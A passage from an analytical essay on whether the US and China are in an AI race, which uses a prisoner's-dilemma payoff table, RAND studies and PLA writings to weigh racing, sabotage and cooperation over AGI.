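People who favor racing often assume that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Xu and Yang did for military AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out that view with the payoffs in the middle column below. Only the order of those payoffs matters. The last column is an invented variation in which any race lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 points because it makes a disaster more likely.

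| What happens | US payoff without added danger | US payoff with added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only the US races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only China races | 0 | −1.5 |

Without the danger, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 points rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. With the danger, racing is still better if China races, but holding back is better if China holds back. Each government should then do what it expects the other to do. A false belief that China is racing could lower each country's score from 3 to 0.5.

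Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a compatible result with a more formal model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, cooperation becomes more stable when governments think the risks of speeding up outweigh the benefits of being first. But the model assumes that both governments perceive the same risks, which may not be true.

Michael Chase and William Marcellino studied the incentives for conflict and cooperation in an August 2025 RAND paper. According to a RAND newsletter, they found that AGI could make a US-China war more likely but could also give both governments reasons to reduce risks together. They concluded that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both better off, though it would take deliberate diplomacy and should begin soon. The incentives conflict because each country has reason to seek a weapon the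 other lacks, but a terrorist with an AI-designed virus threatens both.

A later RAND review of PLA writing on AI, which Chase and Marcellino helped write, found little about the spread of weapons of mass destruction, uncontrolled AI or escalation. These are among the shared dangers that make cooperation attractive. If PLA planners pay them little attention, they will see less reason to hold back than American researchers do. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two countries discuss such topics in official or unofficial talks. The November 2026 warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion suggests that at least the party's theorists have begun to worry about uncontrolled AI.

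### What PLA writers make of American programs

If the spiral argument is right, Chinese texts should cite American programs as a reason to speed up, and some do. Sheng and colleagues call foreign competition the "external driver" (外部驱动) of intelligentization. They write that the major powers are issuing strategies, spending more on research and pulling each other along, and that each wants to avoid an obvious gap in capability. But they also list technical progress and the PLA's own needs as causes, and deny that intelligentization is just a passive response to threats.

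Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, who work at the same college as Rong and Hu, are more specific about the United States. Their *PLA Daily* article of October 2026, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (roughly, "AI is reshaping the command support systems of modern war"), opens with a US Air Force experiment on whether AI can process battlefield data and recommend actions. They describe an American shift from single algorithms to a combination of AI agents, data platforms and large models. Their examples include GenAI.mil, which gives American personnel generative AI for tasks such as analyzing intelligence and interpreting images. They conclude that a military must keep pace with such trends to build the command system it needs.

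They criticize foreign military AI without recommending restraint. They note the controversy over Israeli software that generated lists of people to strike in Gaza, and warn that when algorithms assess the results of attacks, a mistake does more harm the faster the algorithms run. They propose human review and a way to trace who is responsible, but still urge the reader to keep pace. China's defense ministry also objected in March 2026 to the American use of algorithms in war, although PLA units have requested their own targeting software.

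These articles are evidence of a spiral in military AI, but not in AGI. Li and Ji want better command software and drones that work together. Neither they nor Sheng and colleagues call for AGI. An American program to build AGI might provoke a different response, but no one could observe that response until the program existed.

The PLA also has ambitions that American restraint would not remove. Wang and colleagues report that it aims to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. They quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, who wants intelligentization to create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. But American programs still affect how hard the PLA has to work, because each improvement in the US military gives it more to match.

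Chinese readers don't always respond to American strategy with alarm. In a commentary on an American report about AGI strategy, editors at Fudan University were most struck by the "limited but meaningful basis for cooperation" they found in it. They are scholars, not military planners, but their reaction suggests that it matters whether Americans write about AGI as a prize or as a shared danger.

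China could also respond to an American sprint toward general AI with sabotage instead of a sprint of its own. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a simple game in which both countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Sabotage might appeal to a country with too few chips to win a race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, expresses doubt that a threat to disable the other side's AI would be credible without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack that only delayed one laboratory seems much more plausible, and it could still start a crisis.

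### If China's secret plans differ from the open record

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing's support for AI arms control is deceptive because China "intends to cheat". It cites China's military investment and planning for an invasion of Taiwan. This evidence is a good reason to insist on inspections in any agreement, but it doesn't show what kind of AI Beijing wants.

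Suppose a Chinese archive revealed a large secret AGI program. If the program began in 2023, Rendall and colleagues would have to concede that China was already racing and that American restraint had probably not been enough to prevent it. If it began in 2025 and its founding order cited the U.S.-China commission's call for a Manhattan Project, they would have been right about the cause, but the United States would still face a racing rival. Ding would have to concede that Beijing cared more about being first than its public policy suggests, but not that Beijing was right to care. Aschenbrenner's side would have a much stronger case for keeping ahead, but would still have to show that a faster race was worth the risk of losing control.

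The archive might instead show that PLA leaders privately dismissed AGI. Supporters of racing would then have to concede that they had sacrificed a great deal to guard against something unlikely. They could correctly reply that leaders change their minds, but a government that starts late with few chips is easier to stay ahead of.

### If general models are the cheapest way to build specialized tools

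CNAS argues that AGI would give a country power only if it could do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. General-purpose models may already meet that test for some military work. Suppose a separate system costs $2 million for each task, while adapting a general model costs $200,000. Adapting would save money from the first task if the model were free, but only after about 280 tasks if the PLA had to spend $500 million training its own.

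Ding's side would then have to concede that invention and adoption are hard to separate, because one better model could improve hundreds of adapted tools at once.

The supporters of insurance would also have to concede that the PLA's interest in better general models was no longer evidence of a race to AGI. And if the PLA could download a model a few months after the leading developers built something similar, being first would be worth little for this purpose.

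The spiral argument would remain plausible, but its remedy would become harder to carry out. An agreement to limit general models would also limit tools both militaries use every day, and inspectors looking at a large training run could not easily tell whether its purpose was AGI or better logistics software. RAND (2026) divides the competition into five races, including races to develop AGI, gain military benefit and spread adoption across the economy. A new data center in Inner Mongolia could serve all three, and an analyst in Washington already worried about AGI would probably assume it was built for AGI.
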